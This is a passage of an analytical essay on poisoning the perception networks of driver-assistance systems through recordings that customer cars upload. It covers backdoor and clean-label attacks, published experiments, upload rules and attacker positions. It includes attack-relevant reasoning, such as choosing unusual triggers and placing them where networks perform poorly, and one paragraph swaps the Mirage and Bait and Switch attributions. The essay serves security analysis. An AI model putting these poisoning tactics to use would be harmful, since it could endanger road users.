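# Poisoning driving perception through data collected from customer vehicles

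## How customer vehicles supply training data, and what poisoning is

Driver-assistance systems in modern cars find lane lines, traffic signs, pedestrians and other vehicles with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples rather than follow rules written by an engineer. Engineers call this part of the system perception. Each example consists of a camera image or short video clip, sometimes with radar or laser-scanner (LiDAR) measurements, and a label that gives the right answer, such as the course of the lane line or the type of sign. Carmakers make some of these recordings with their own test cars. Several now also collect recordings from customers' cars, retrain their networks on them, and send the improved networks back as software updates.

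Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that a network trained on them makes errors that suit the attacker. Customer fleets make this concern more concrete because they record public streets, where anyone can place an object. Whether placing an object there is enough to influence the next network depends on each step between the camera and the finished update.

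### The fleet loop

The industry calls this cycle a "data flywheel" or "data engine"; a plainer name is the fleet loop. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm that follows the dataset lifecycle of the ISO/PAS 8800 safety specification, describes the steps. Cars in service reveal a network's wrong predictions. The developer sends those cases for new labels, retrains the network on the updated dataset and installs it in the cars, where its next errors start the cycle again.

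The loop starts with the network already in the car, which can be useful to its developer even when it is not driving. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, extracts of which Automotive Testing Technology International published in February 2018, Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars were testing its technology in "shadow mode", in which features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". The network makes predictions while a person drives, and the company compares them with what the driver did. If the network predicted that the lane would run straight on and the driver steered left, one of them was probably wrong, and the scene is worth reviewing. Tesla told the department that it had not tested any cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads in the 2017 reporting year. It relied instead on data that customers' cars sent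 over the air, plus its own engineering fleet and tests elsewhere. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still lists shadow-mode operation and crowdsourced vehicles among the main sources of real-world driving data.

A car with several cameras produces far more video than anyone would want to transmit, so software on the car applies a condition, called the upload rule, to choose what to send. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a patent application by Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision team, describes one design. A small classifier reads an intermediate result of the driving network and computes a score, which is one factor in whether the car sends some of its sensor data to the developer. The application does not prove that the design runs in every car. Rules of this kind tend to favour rare scenes, and carmakers value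 customer vehicles for recording such scenes. BMW Group calls recordings of rare traffic situations "indispensable" for training, since test fleets and simulations can hardly reproduce them.

Volkswagen started using camera images from customers' cars later than Tesla did. Volkswagen Group's September 2024 press release, *Learning from Data*, announced that the group's brands would use sensor data and, "more recently", image data from customer vehicles to improve their assistance systems. Customers must consent, and they receive the improvements through software updates. The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, noted that the Volkswagen companies would be using customers' cars for this purpose for the first time, in addition to specially marked development vehicles. It also reported the company's assurance that the cars do not transmit data continuously. According to All About Industries'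 *Volkswagen Optimizes ADAS and AD With Data From Real Traffic Situations*, the programme is expanding to around 40 European countries, first with the Volkswagen passenger-car brand and then with Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, Audi, Cupra, Škoda and Porsche.

Staff and software select which of the raw recordings to keep, and people or larger models label them. Electrek's *Tesla releases new footage of auto labeling tool for its self-driving effort* (2021) reported that Tesla had hired thousands of human labellers and was building software to take over much of their work. The developer then retrains the network, tests the new version and releases it to the fleet. If the upload rule works as Karpathy's application describes, the release also changes what the cars send next, because the score depends on the internals of the network being replaced.

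### What the mileage figures count

Tesla publishes a running total of miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its system that steers, brakes and navigates while the owner watches the road. On 25 November 2026, Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, a Hindi-language news report, gave the total as 18.0 billion miles, about 7.2 billion of them in cities. The latest billion had taken a little over three weeks. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) gives 1.74 million active FSD customers for the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier. Tesla's customer count includes outright purchases and monthly subscriptions but not free trials.

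The mileage measures how far Tesla's fleet has driven on FSD (Supervised), not the size of a training set. Abbaspour and colleagues come close to treating it as the size of a training set when they write that Tesla's data engine "has ingested over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data". They cite Tesla's FSD safety page, consulted on 3 April 2026, and the number fits the page's history. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported 6.4 billion miles there when the counter went live in November 2025. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reported 8.4 billion around the start of March, and by May Carscoops was reporting more than 10 billion.

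But the counter measures the distance that owners have driven with the system switched on, according to Tesla North, rather than the amount of data collected. Amar Ujala explains that the number comes from the trip mileage and driving-mode record that a car sends Tesla when it shifts into Park. A mile on the counter therefore shows that the car reported its mileage, but not whether it uploaded any video. Miles that a person drives by hand while a network runs in shadow mode can also supply training examples, but they don't appear on the counter. The 9 billion figure is a sound measure of mileage, but there is no support for treating it as a quantity of ingested data. The confusion may have started with Tesla. Teslarati reports Elon Musk's estimate that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles "of training data", and news outlets then compared the counter with that threshold.

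In posts that Electrek reported in 2021, when the fleet exceeded a million cars, Karpathy described the labelled multi-camera video dataset behind one project as "large (100K+)", without giving the unit. Whatever the unit, a curated set of about that size is a tiny fraction of what the cameras on a million cars capture, and an attacker's recording can affect training only if it is selected for the set.

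### Poisoning and attacks on a finished network

Much of the published work on fooling cars concerns evasion attacks rather than poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a network that has already been trained. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), a survey led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the standard example of graffiti on a stop sign that makes a classifier label it a yield sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign. The classifier read the sign as 80 km/h, an error that lasts only while the mirror is in place.

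Poisoning happens earlier than evasion and its effects last longer. The attacker changes the data the network learns from, so the error becomes part of the trained network. The next software update then carries it to every car that receives the new version, including cars that never passed the place where the attacker worked. Gupta and Passerone draw this distinction by classifying attacks according to whether they enter through the data, the model or the input. Poisoning is also harder. An evasion attacker can compute a change against a fixed network, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out, whereas a poisoner must target a network that is still adapting to its data.

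When a fleet's recordings are used for retraining, the same physical object can serve as both an evasion attack and a poisoning attack, so the two are sometimes confused. Suppose a sticker on a sign fools the network in today's cars, a car uploads the scene, and a labeller marks the sign correctly. Retraining on that recording may well fix the error. A recorded evasion attack becomes poisoning only if training on it makes the next network learn something false.

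That false lesson can take two shapes. One is general degradation: somebody gives random labels to a tenth of the sign images, and the new network misreads all kinds of signs more often than the old one did. The other is a backdoor, a learned fault that stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when a chosen object, pattern or behaviour, the trigger, is present. A network with a backdoor might read every normal stop sign correctly and report a speed limit whenever the stop sign has a small yellow square stuck to it. (Some authors keep the word "poisoning" for degradation and treat backdoors separately. Data poisoning in the sense used here covers both.)

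Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider a backdoor more serious in practice than degraded performance. A degraded network performs visibly worse, so it is unlikely to reach production, while a network with a backdoor passes ordinary tests. This argument is persuasive when the damage affects performance generally, but less so when it is confined to something rare, such as tram signals, where a large drop in performance would barely change an average score.

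Attacks can also be divided by whether their labels are correct. The obvious way to build the stop-sign backdoor is with wrong labels. The attacker adds the yellow square to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The network learns to link the square to that label because the square is the one thing those images have in common, but any person who looks at one can see that the label is false. In clean-label poisoning, a careful human would call every label correct, but the examples together form a misleading pattern. In a hypothetical case, an attacker leaves two orange barrels at the kerb only on stretches where the lane bends left. Each label traces the painted line accurately. If enough of these recordings enter the training set, the network may still learn that barrels go with a left-hand bend, and predict one on a straight road where barrels happen to stand. The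 distinction matters for customer fleets because a person who can only rearrange a street cannot write a false label directly.

### Three measures

Experiments on poisoning report three numbers, and each is easy to misread.

The *poisoning rate* is the number of poisoned examples in a training set divided by the total number of examples in that set. The set has to be named, because the same attack gives different rates against different sets. Suppose 500 poisoned clips get into the training data. The rate is 1% if the developer fine-tunes the network on 50,000 new clips, but 0.01% if it is measured against an archive of 5 million. For the reasons above, Tesla's count of 18 billion miles can't be used to work out the size of a training set, so nobody can use it to convert a laboratory's poisoning rate into a number of street corners.

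The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the network makes the error the attacker wants. If 200 test images show a stop sign with the yellow square and the network classifies 180 of them as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%. The error is harder to define for lanes than for signs, because researchers must choose how far the predicted line has to move before it counts, and a smaller required shift gives a higher rate. A 90% rate on images also doesn't mean that nine in ten cars would run the stop sign, since a moving car's camera captures the same sign in many successive frames and the car may act on several of them together.

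*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs that contain no trigger. Fernández Llorca and colleagues use a near-equivalent term, "benign accuracy", for accuracy when no attacker is present. Degradation lowers clean accuracy. A good backdoor barely changes it, so high clean accuracy is poor evidence that a network has no backdoor. For the same reason, an attack success rate means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

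### Three positions for an attacker

How hard any of this is depends on what the attacker can reach.

The scene-only attacker is in the weakest position, able to change the street but not to touch files, labels or vehicles. They can paint, park, stick things to signs and leave barrels at the kerb. They cannot control or find out whether a participating car drove past, whether its upload rule fired, whether anyone selected the clip or what label it got. They also cannot easily test the result, because they would have to find a car with the new version and drive it past the trigger.

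An attacker who controls a participating vehicle has more options. An owner who has consented to data collection can choose the route, pass the same planted object fifty times, and give the cameras a good view. The owner also controls the driving, which may matter as much as the view. Electrek quotes Musk as saying that drivers are in effect "labeling reality" by the way they drive. If a developer uses steering or braking as evidence of the right answer, a driver who brakes with nothing in the way supplies part of the label. A more skilled owner might tamper with the cameras or the software and send recordings of scenes that never existed. The defense against this is to check where a recording came from.

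The third attacker can edit files or labels. This could be an employee, a labelling contractor or an intruder in the developer's systems. Electrek reported thousands of people labelling at Tesla, so employees alone may be a large group. This attacker can pick the examples, set the labels and control the poisoning rate, none of which the scene-only attacker can do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues assume much of this access when they define a poisoning attack as one in which "an attacker alters training data". A result obtained with this access shows that a network can learn the fault, but not whether an attacker who can only alter the scene could teach it.

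### The record of real incidents

Fernández Llorca and colleagues also looked for cases outside the laboratory. They grade attacks on vehicle AI by how close the attacks have come to real traffic: a weakness shown on an unrelated task (level I), on a driving task (level II), or on a vehicle or test rig (level III), and a reported vulnerability affecting a car on the road (level IV). Nearly all the poisoning and backdoor studies they tabulate are at level II. One study reaches level III, showing on a small testbed vehicle that a backdoor can make a lane detector give the wrong output. None reaches level IV, and the researchers state that neither the media nor earlier research had recorded a poisoning incident.

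Their search ended in early 2024, so it is out of date at the end of 2026, and the exposure has grown since. According to the yearly totals that Teslarati reports, Tesla's customers had driven about 750 million supervised miles by the end of 2023, roughly 1/24 of the November 2026 figure. Volkswagen had not yet announced its use of customers' camera images.

Even for the period it covers, an empty record is weaker evidence than it looks. A backdoor causes errors only when its trigger is present, and those errors would look like any other perception failure. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention real incidents involving vehicle vision systems, including a Tesla that hit a truck. Observers generally assume these were innocent malfunctions, and they are very likely right. But crash investigators often need the manufacturer's help just to read the data a car recorded, and to link an error to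 poisoning they would also have to trace it to the examples the network was trained on. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers keep version trees linking each trained network to its training data. Without these trees, investigators would probably attribute a crash caused by a poisoned network to an ordinary error.

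## Poisoning by changing only what the cameras see

An attacker who can change only the scene cannot write false labels, so they have to teach the network a false association by planting an object that coincides with whatever the network is supposed to learn, like the orange barrels at left-hand bends. Researchers call such an association a spurious correlation, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. The attacker has to create this correlation while cars are recording, then break it once the retrained network is on the road.

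Ordinary training offers no protection against this. The developer adjusts the network to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the network's answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The sum doesn't specify which part of the image the network should use. If a picture of a dog is beside every green light, the dog predicts "green" just as accurately as the green lamp does, and it may be easier to detect because it covers more of the image.

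The worse the network is at reading the lamps, the more it will probably come to rely on the dog, because the shortcut can remove more of its error. If it already reads the lamps almost perfectly, there is little error left to remove, and training will hardly push it towards the dog.

### The Bait and Switch experiment

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, tried this on a traffic-light classifier in CARLA, a driving simulator. In their scenario, a developer trains the classifier in town A, then retrains it in town B, where the lights look different. The attacker installs electronic billboards beside some of town B's lights, or rents space on existing ones. While a car collects the retraining data, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. An honest human labels every light correctly. After the classifier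 is retrained, the attacker changes which picture goes with which colour.

The classifier was a ResNet18, a common image network, with about 11 million adjustable parameters and one output for each colour. Town A had 24 traffic lights and town B had 37. The researchers kept only images taken within 35 metres of a light, which left 10,400 images per colour in town A and 12,400 in town B.

Before retraining, the network scored 99.57% in town A but only 65.51% in town B, so the developer had a good reason to retrain it. Retraining on clean data raised the town B score to 98.25%, even though the test images had billboards in them. This shows that the billboards don't fool an unpoisoned network, so any accuracy lost under attack is due to the poisoned training data.

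The researchers then poisoned from 3 to all 37 of the lights, choosing them at random and repeating the runs. They measured accuracy with the pictures swapped, both at the lights that had billboards during retraining and across the whole town.

| Lights poisoned, of 37 | Share of town B's lights | Accuracy at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards at new locations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean retraining) | 0% | 98.25% | – |
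| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | – |

Three billboards were enough to lower the network's performance by about 21 percentage points at the traffic lights where they stood. Performance also fell at new locations, though by less, so the network had not simply memorised the three original sites. Moving the billboards a few metres between training and testing made little difference, and neither did using other pictures.

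The bottom row is less dramatic than it looks. In the test, the cat accompanied green lights, the fish red ones and the dog yellow ones, so every billboard showed the wrong animal for its light. A network that followed only the billboards would have scored zero. This one got a third of the images right, the same as guessing, so the lamps still influenced its answers even though every light in the retraining set had a billboard beside it.

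The choice of swap affects how dangerous the errors are. A network that relied on the billboards would classify a red light as yellow and a green light as red. It would not classify a red light as green, because the dog never appeared beside a red light in the test. Patel and colleagues describe that more dangerous swap when they introduce the attack, but they report only overall accuracy, so the number of red lights the network classified as green is unknown.

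Developers often retrain only the last layers of a network, which is faster and preserves more of what it learned before. Retraining fewer layers weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy at those lights was 62.41% when the researchers retrained the whole network, 65.66% when they retrained 42% of the parameters and 73.66% when they retrained 21%. They don't report scores for partly retrained networks without poisoned data, so some of the remaining error could come from weaker adaptation to town B rather than from the poison.

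### Would the poisoned network pass an ordinary test?

Patel and colleagues do not report the poisoned network's accuracy when nobody swaps the pictures, which a developer would want to know. Two tests are missing. One would leave the original pictures on the billboards, and the network would probably do well because it trained under those conditions. The other would remove the billboards altogether, which is closer to an acceptance test on ordinary streets.

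Without these figures, it isn't clear whether the experiment produced a backdoor or general degradation. When three lights were poisoned, the other 34 still provided ordinary training examples, so I would expect the network to remain accurate on lights without billboards, though a developer should check this. When all 37 were poisoned, the retraining data included no lights without billboards. The network's accuracy on such lights may have dropped noticeably, which could make the most damaging version of the attack also the easiest to detect.

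The experiment is also limited as a model of a real fleet. It ran in simulation, on one small classifier that judged single images, whereas a car can compare many frames of the same light as it approaches. The billboards also had to change in step with the signals. To do this on a real street, an attacker would need a camera pointed at the lamps or access to the signal controller, and would have to keep the setup working for as long as cars were collecting data.

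Scale is a bigger problem. Town B supplied 37,200 retraining images, and if every light contributed equally, the three billboards appeared in about 3,000 of them, or 8%. If a developer retrained on 10,000 lights from many cities, three billboards would be at only 0.03% of the lights, and the attacker would need about 810 billboards to get back to 8%. A fixed number of poisoned images might be enough whatever the size of the set, but the experiment can't settle this because the set stayed the same size throughout.

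### Real objects as triggers

Two studies led by Emily Wenger at the University of Chicago use photographs of real objects instead of simulated billboards. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects that served as triggers, such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They labelled the pictures containing triggers as somebody else and trained face-recognition networks on the mixture. Six of the seven objects gave attack success rates above 90% in their main network, with almost no loss of accuracy on pictures without triggers. The backdoor also worked when images were blurred, compressed or noisy, as it would need to on a road.

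The seventh object, a pair of earrings, had a success rate of only 69%. The researchers traced this to the earrings' position, because face-recognition networks give little weight to the edge of the face. When they moved the earrings onto the face, the rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off the face, the rate fell to 81%. Similarly, an object beside a traffic light would probably work better for an attacker on the street than the same object across the road.

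In the other study, *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary objects in photographs nobody staged can work as triggers, so an attacker doesn't have to plant one. They mapped two large public image collections as networks of objects, linked any two that appeared in the same images, and looked for well-connected objects such as jeans, chain-link fences and wheels. They then gave the images containing the chosen object a false label. On one collection, models trained on the relabelled images assigned 68% of trigger images to the attacker's label, while clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%.

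Neither study shows that an attacker who changes only the scene would succeed, because both relied on false labels. They also used a lot of poisoned data. The face-recognition attacks needed to poison 15–25% of the training set, and the main experiments on natural triggers poisoned 20%.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They photographed one person wearing sunglasses, labelled the photographs correctly, and added them to that person's training images. Then they checked whether the model would identify a second person in the same sunglasses as the first. This is about as near as a face-recognition experiment gets to a scene-only attack, since the attacker controls only what is in front of the camera. The attack success rate was 0% in four of five pairs of people, whether the sunglasses photographs made up 5% or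 10% of the first person's images.

The fifth pair reached 35% at the lower rate and 81.5% at the higher one. But the network made the mistake 26% of the time with no sunglasses pictures added, so the planted photographs had strengthened an existing correlation. The researchers suspect that the target's eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses, and the success rate fell sharply when they removed the training images with the strongest resemblance.

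One likely reason that correctly labelled billboards worked when correctly labelled sunglasses mostly didn't is that the traffic-light classifier had more left to learn. It misread a third of the lights in town B before retraining, whereas the face network had already trained on a large collection of faces and could identify the target without help from the sunglasses. The billboards also covered all three colours, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, while the sunglasses had to produce one particular wrong name. If the first explanation is right, a fleet's network is most exposed when it is new to a region or a type of sign, and least exposed on things it already does well, though nobody has tested this directly.

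Dao and colleagues got much better results once they edited the image files. Their best method made faint changes to the pixels, left no sunglasses visible in the poisoned pictures, and succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time across all five pairs. With cats and a tennis ball, it never got past about 36%, so a small object can remain a poor trigger even when the attacker edits the files. *Narcissus* (2022) likewise needed to alter only 0.05% of a training set, but with specially crafted images. The impressive results for clean-label poisoning tend to come from attackers who can edit images this way, so those results shouldn't be used to estimate what someone could achieve with a billboard.

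### A later claim, using LiDAR

In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) report a scene-only attack on LiDAR, which records a scene as a cloud of points where laser pulses bounced back. They designed a dense cluster of points that a stand-in detector strongly associates with cars. They added it to cars in 16 of the 3,260 training frames they used from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and kept the correct "car" labels. After retraining the PointPillars detector on these frames, they added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, and the detector reported 73% of them as cars.

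Parsons and Li describe the attacker inconsistently. In their threat model, the attacker inserts poisoned samples into the dataset, for example by compromising data collection. In their conclusion, the attacker cannot submit samples and can only place an object where a recording vehicle will pass. The experiment matches the threat model, since they inserted the points digitally and never built the object. They acknowledge this and call the work a simulation-based proof of feasibility.

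Building it may be harder than they suggest. They illustrate a buildable device about 0.4 metres across, small enough to mount on a bicycle. But few pedestrians and cyclists were misclassified as cars until the cluster's radius reached one metre, so the version that worked was about two metres wide. Adding points to a file also leaves all the points behind them in place, whereas a real object would block some of the laser pulses.

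A more basic problem with reading the 73% as a measure of poisoning is that Parsons and Li report no test of an unpoisoned detector on pedestrians carrying the cluster. A thousand extra points around a pedestrian might well confuse any detector, in which case part of the effect is an evasion attack. Their test of a random cluster of the same size suggests this, since the detector mistook 42% of the pedestrians and cyclists for cars and missed the rest. However, that detector had also trained on the random cluster, so the comparison measures what the careful design adds, not what the poisoning adds. Poisoning 24 times as many frames raised the success rate only from 73% to 83%, which could mean that the detector learns the trigger very quickly or that it needed little training to be fooled by it.

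In *Mirage*, Patel and colleagues tested a clean network on the altered scenes but didn't report how the poisoned network handled ordinary ones. In *Bait and Switch*, Parsons and Li tested their poisoned detector on ordinary scenes but didn't report how a clean detector handled the altered ones. On ordinary scenes, the poisoned detector's average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, was 6.1 points below the original detector's. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of that loss to the extra training rather than the poison. A convincing demonstration would need both tests.

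Parsons and Li name two earlier physical clean-label backdoors for driving cameras: *Bait and Switch* and the attack in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022). The second edits image files so that their labels become wrong when software resizes them. Of the three attacks, only *Bait and Switch* poisoned a network by changing the scene alone, and that scene was simulated.

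### Why not fool the finished network?

Someone who can put a billboard beside a traffic light can also attack the network that is already in the cars. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) showed that a trained classifier misread many specially altered images even after they were printed on paper and photographed with a phone. The mirror that caused a 30 km/h sign to be read as 80 is a more recent example. Compared with these attacks, poisoning the training data and waiting for the next software update seems an indirect way to cause an accident.

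The objection is mostly right about the effort involved. A direct attack needs one object in one place. A poisoner needs enough objects to influence the training set, has to leave them there while cars record, and in an attack like *Bait and Switch* must return to make the swap. Gupta and Passerone point out that degrading a network's overall performance usually requires access to more of the data than causing errors on a chosen subset of inputs. An attacker who can place objects at only a few street corners would therefore do better to target a narrow set of inputs.

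The direct attack also has the advantage of working as soon as a car drives past, while poisoning takes at least one full cycle of the fleet loop. A scene-only attacker can't track what happens to the recordings, so if the poisoning fails, they can't tell what to change.

Poisoning seems to have a wider reach than a direct attack, since an update spreads the fault across the fleet, but this advantage is limited if the attacker has to place the trigger by hand. The fault can then cause harm only in the places the attacker visits, as with a direct attack. Poisoning does let the attacker choose a harmless-looking trigger, such as a billboard with a dog on it, which is legal and which nobody would think to take down. The billboards in *Bait and Switch* had no noticeable effect on a clean network, and Wenger and colleagues similarly contrast their everyday objects with the custom-made glasses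 and patches of earlier evasion attacks.

The attack would reach much further if the trigger were an object already found on many streets, but the attacker would then lose control of it. Wenger and colleagues excluded human features such as eyes and hands from their list of natural triggers because these would set off the backdoor by accident. When Dao and colleagues used a fake beard as the trigger, similar-looking objects set off the backdoor in about half of the test images, and the real trigger worked for the wrong people in 12.5% of them. They cut the rate for the wrong people to 3.9% by adjusting how they edited the poisoned images, which an attacker who can change only the scene cannot do. On the road, a backdoor that responds to any orange barrel would soon cause repeated strange errors at roadworks, and the developer would collect those scenes and retrain on them.

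A direct attack is therefore better in almost every respect for causing a single crash at a chosen place. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants a lasting weakness in a whole fleet, can wait for it, and doesn't much mind if a particular attempt fails. Fewer attackers fit that description, but a well-funded one could.

Even these attackers might not need to plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 natural backdoors in 56 networks downloaded from the internet that were not known to have been poisoned. An attacker who could search a carmaker's network this way might find a usable fault without waiting for an update. But Tao and colleagues could examine the networks directly, while a person on the street would have to look for such faults by putting objects in front of a car and watching what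 it does.

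## How recordings are selected for training

Most of what a car's cameras record never leaves the car. A recording has to pass the upload rule on the car and then a further selection by the developer before anyone labels it. An attacker could therefore plant objects at many street corners without affecting the next network.

Both filters look for unusual scenes. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, gives the reason in *Diagnosing the Long Tail*: most driving data shows ordinary lane following in predictable traffic. Collecting more of it brings diminishing returns on rare cases, where developers most need low error rates. A strange object planted at the roadside may therefore be more likely to reach the training set than an ordinary one.

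### What makes a car upload a recording

Some upload rules respond to what the driver or the car does. On Volkswagen's cars, the emergency braking assistant, full braking by the driver or a sudden swerve can each start a transmission, according to Volkswagen Group. The car then sends camera images, the objects its sensors detected, its speed and its steering angle. (CleanTechnica's copy of the Volkswagen Group release gives its date as 19 January 2026, not September 2024.)

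Other rules detect disagreement between a network in shadow mode and the driver, or between two sensors. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reported that Tesla's engineers had found more than 200 similar conditions while building a dataset for object detection. Some covered inconsistencies between two cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others identified situations likely to need special care, such as tunnel entrances and cars with things on the roof.

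A developer can also collect recordings of something specific from the fleet. In Karpathy's design, on which the European Patent Office granted Tesla a patent in May 2025, engineers train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures of what they want, such as a tyre lying in the road, and send it to the cars. The classifier scores each scene between −1 and 1, and the car might upload those that score above 0.5. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a news item on Tesla's methods, describes this kind of search for partly hidden stop signs.

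The search returned tens of thousands of new examples, which gives some idea of how many pictures a developer may gather for a single concept. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* adds that Tesla used the examples to improve the network's accuracy.

Rules can combine several signals. Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner built a research prototype with one rule for braking in the dark, one for rough road surfaces and one for frames that contain a chosen object, such as a bicycle (*A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, 2026). They tested it on recorded data, not in a customer fleet.

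In Karpathy's design, the car can limit itself to one upload every 30 minutes, or keep only the best-scoring view of a place within ten minutes. Under the 30-minute limit, an owner who wanted fifty uploads of the same planted object would need about 25 hours of driving. But the server can detect that many cars have sent recordings from one place, such as a ramp with an obstruction on it, and instruct other cars nearby to send theirs even if their scores are low. A planted object that a few cars had flagged could then end up in recordings from every angle.

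The dog billboard from *Bait and Switch* would set off few of these rules by itself, because drivers don't brake for it and it doesn't confuse a clean network. Cars might still upload the scene if the network was performing badly on the lights, as it was in town B before retraining. Images of a harmless object can therefore reach the developer because of an unrelated error. An attacker would benefit from choosing a place where the network already performs badly, because cars upload more from there and learning a shortcut would reduce the network's error more.

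### Searches for rare scenes

After upload, the developer searches the recordings again. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company, did this to build a public dataset of rare driving situations. The recordings came from Waymo's own driving logs, so the paper shows how a developer chooses among recordings, but not what customers' cars upload.

Waymo sorted its logs into eleven categories, using labels that its software had already attached to objects, maps and movements. The construction category includes abnormal road surfaces and road closures that force a change of route. The foreign object debris category includes animals, large boxes, and glass or metal in the car's path. For the Spotlight category, Waymo used its sister company's Gemini model to search the database for particular rare objects.

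From one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original mileage. Ordinary footage is almost never kept, but a box in the road or a strange arrangement of barriers matches the search criteria.

Xu, Lin and colleagues did not plant anything, so we can only infer that recordings of a planted object would be kept at a higher rate than others. If reviewers kept one in ten recordings of a fake roadworks site, for example, that would be about 300 times the overall rate of 0.03%. But many of Xu, Lin and colleagues' criteria require the object to affect the drive. Two barrels at the kerb might not count as construction if every car passes them without slowing down. Something that blocks the lane is more likely to count, but somebody is also more likely to clear it away before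 many cars have passed.

Selected recordings aren't always used for training either. Of the 4,021 segments in the finished dataset, 2,037 went into the training set and the rest into validation and test sets. A poisoned recording in a test set doesn't affect what the network learns, though it could distort the measured accuracy.

### How many poisoned examples to expect

The steps from street to training set multiply together:

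E = S × V × u × s

E is the expected number of poisoned examples, S the number of sites, V the number of times participating cars pass each site, u the probability that a pass leads to an upload, and s the probability that the developer selects an uploaded recording for training.

Take an invented case with 20 sites and 5,000 passes at each. If 1% of passes lead to an upload and the developer selects 20% of the uploads, the result is

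20 × 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 200.

The cars pass the objects 100,000 times, upload 1,000 recordings and contribute 200 training examples. None of these figures comes from a carmaker. The attacker can directly influence only the number of passes, by picking busy roads, but that number depends on how many participating cars use the road, which the attacker cannot count from the roadside.

The formula gives an average, and the real number could be far from it. Passes at one site are not independent, because whatever sets off the upload rule for one car will often set it off for the next. If the rule fires on 20% of passes at one of the twenty sites and never at the others, the average upload probability is still 1% and the expected number is still 200, but all 200 examples show the same site. The network might then learn to associate the label with the whole site rather than with the planted object,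 and the trigger would work poorly elsewhere.

The probabilities can also affect each other. If the server requested recordings from every nearby car, u would rise from 0.01 to nearly 1, and the formula would give almost 20,000 examples. But a developer has little use for 20,000 pictures of the same twenty sites, so s would probably fall.

### Which denominator matters

Those 200 examples are about 2% of a set with 10,000 clean examples of the same concept, such as left-hand bends, but only 0.002% of a training set with 10 million frames.

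Both figures assume that each recording contributes one frame. A 20-second clip at ten frames per second, the format of the WOD-E2E training data, has 200 frames from each camera. If the developer used all the frames from one camera, the attacker's 200 recordings would supply 40,000 frames, or 0.4% of the 10 million. Because many of those frames would be nearly alike, they would probably add much less to training than 40,000 separate scenes, so a comparison should use the same unit, recordings or frames, on both sides.

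For a spurious correlation, the poisoned share of examples of the same concept is usually more informative than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. A network learns little about recognising a sharp bend from millions of motorway frames without one. The 8% in *Bait and Switch* was a share of examples of the same concept, since its retraining set contained only traffic lights from one town.

A third count may matter even more, namely how often the planted object appears without the label the attacker wants. Suppose the training set already has 4,000 pictures of orange barrels on straight roads. If the attacker adds 200 at left-hand bends, fewer than 5% of the barrel pictures show such a bend, so a barrel is a poor predictor of one. An object that appears nowhere else in the data would predict the bend every time. This gives the attacker another reason to choose an unusual object, besides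 any advantage in selection. The developer's unpoisoned recordings of the same object can also weaken the attack without anyone noticing.

Researchers commonly report the poisoned share of the training set. This makes experiments easier to compare, but it doesn't establish whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned examples. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, use this share as one measure of an attack's strength and note that a stronger attack may also be easier to detect.

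To separate the effects of the number and share of poisoned examples, researchers would have to enlarge the clean set while keeping the number fixed, then enlarge both sets while keeping the share fixed. Neither *Bait and Switch* nor *Mirage* did this, so nobody can convert 2% or 0.002% into a probability that an attack on a fleet would succeed.

### When the network picks the examples

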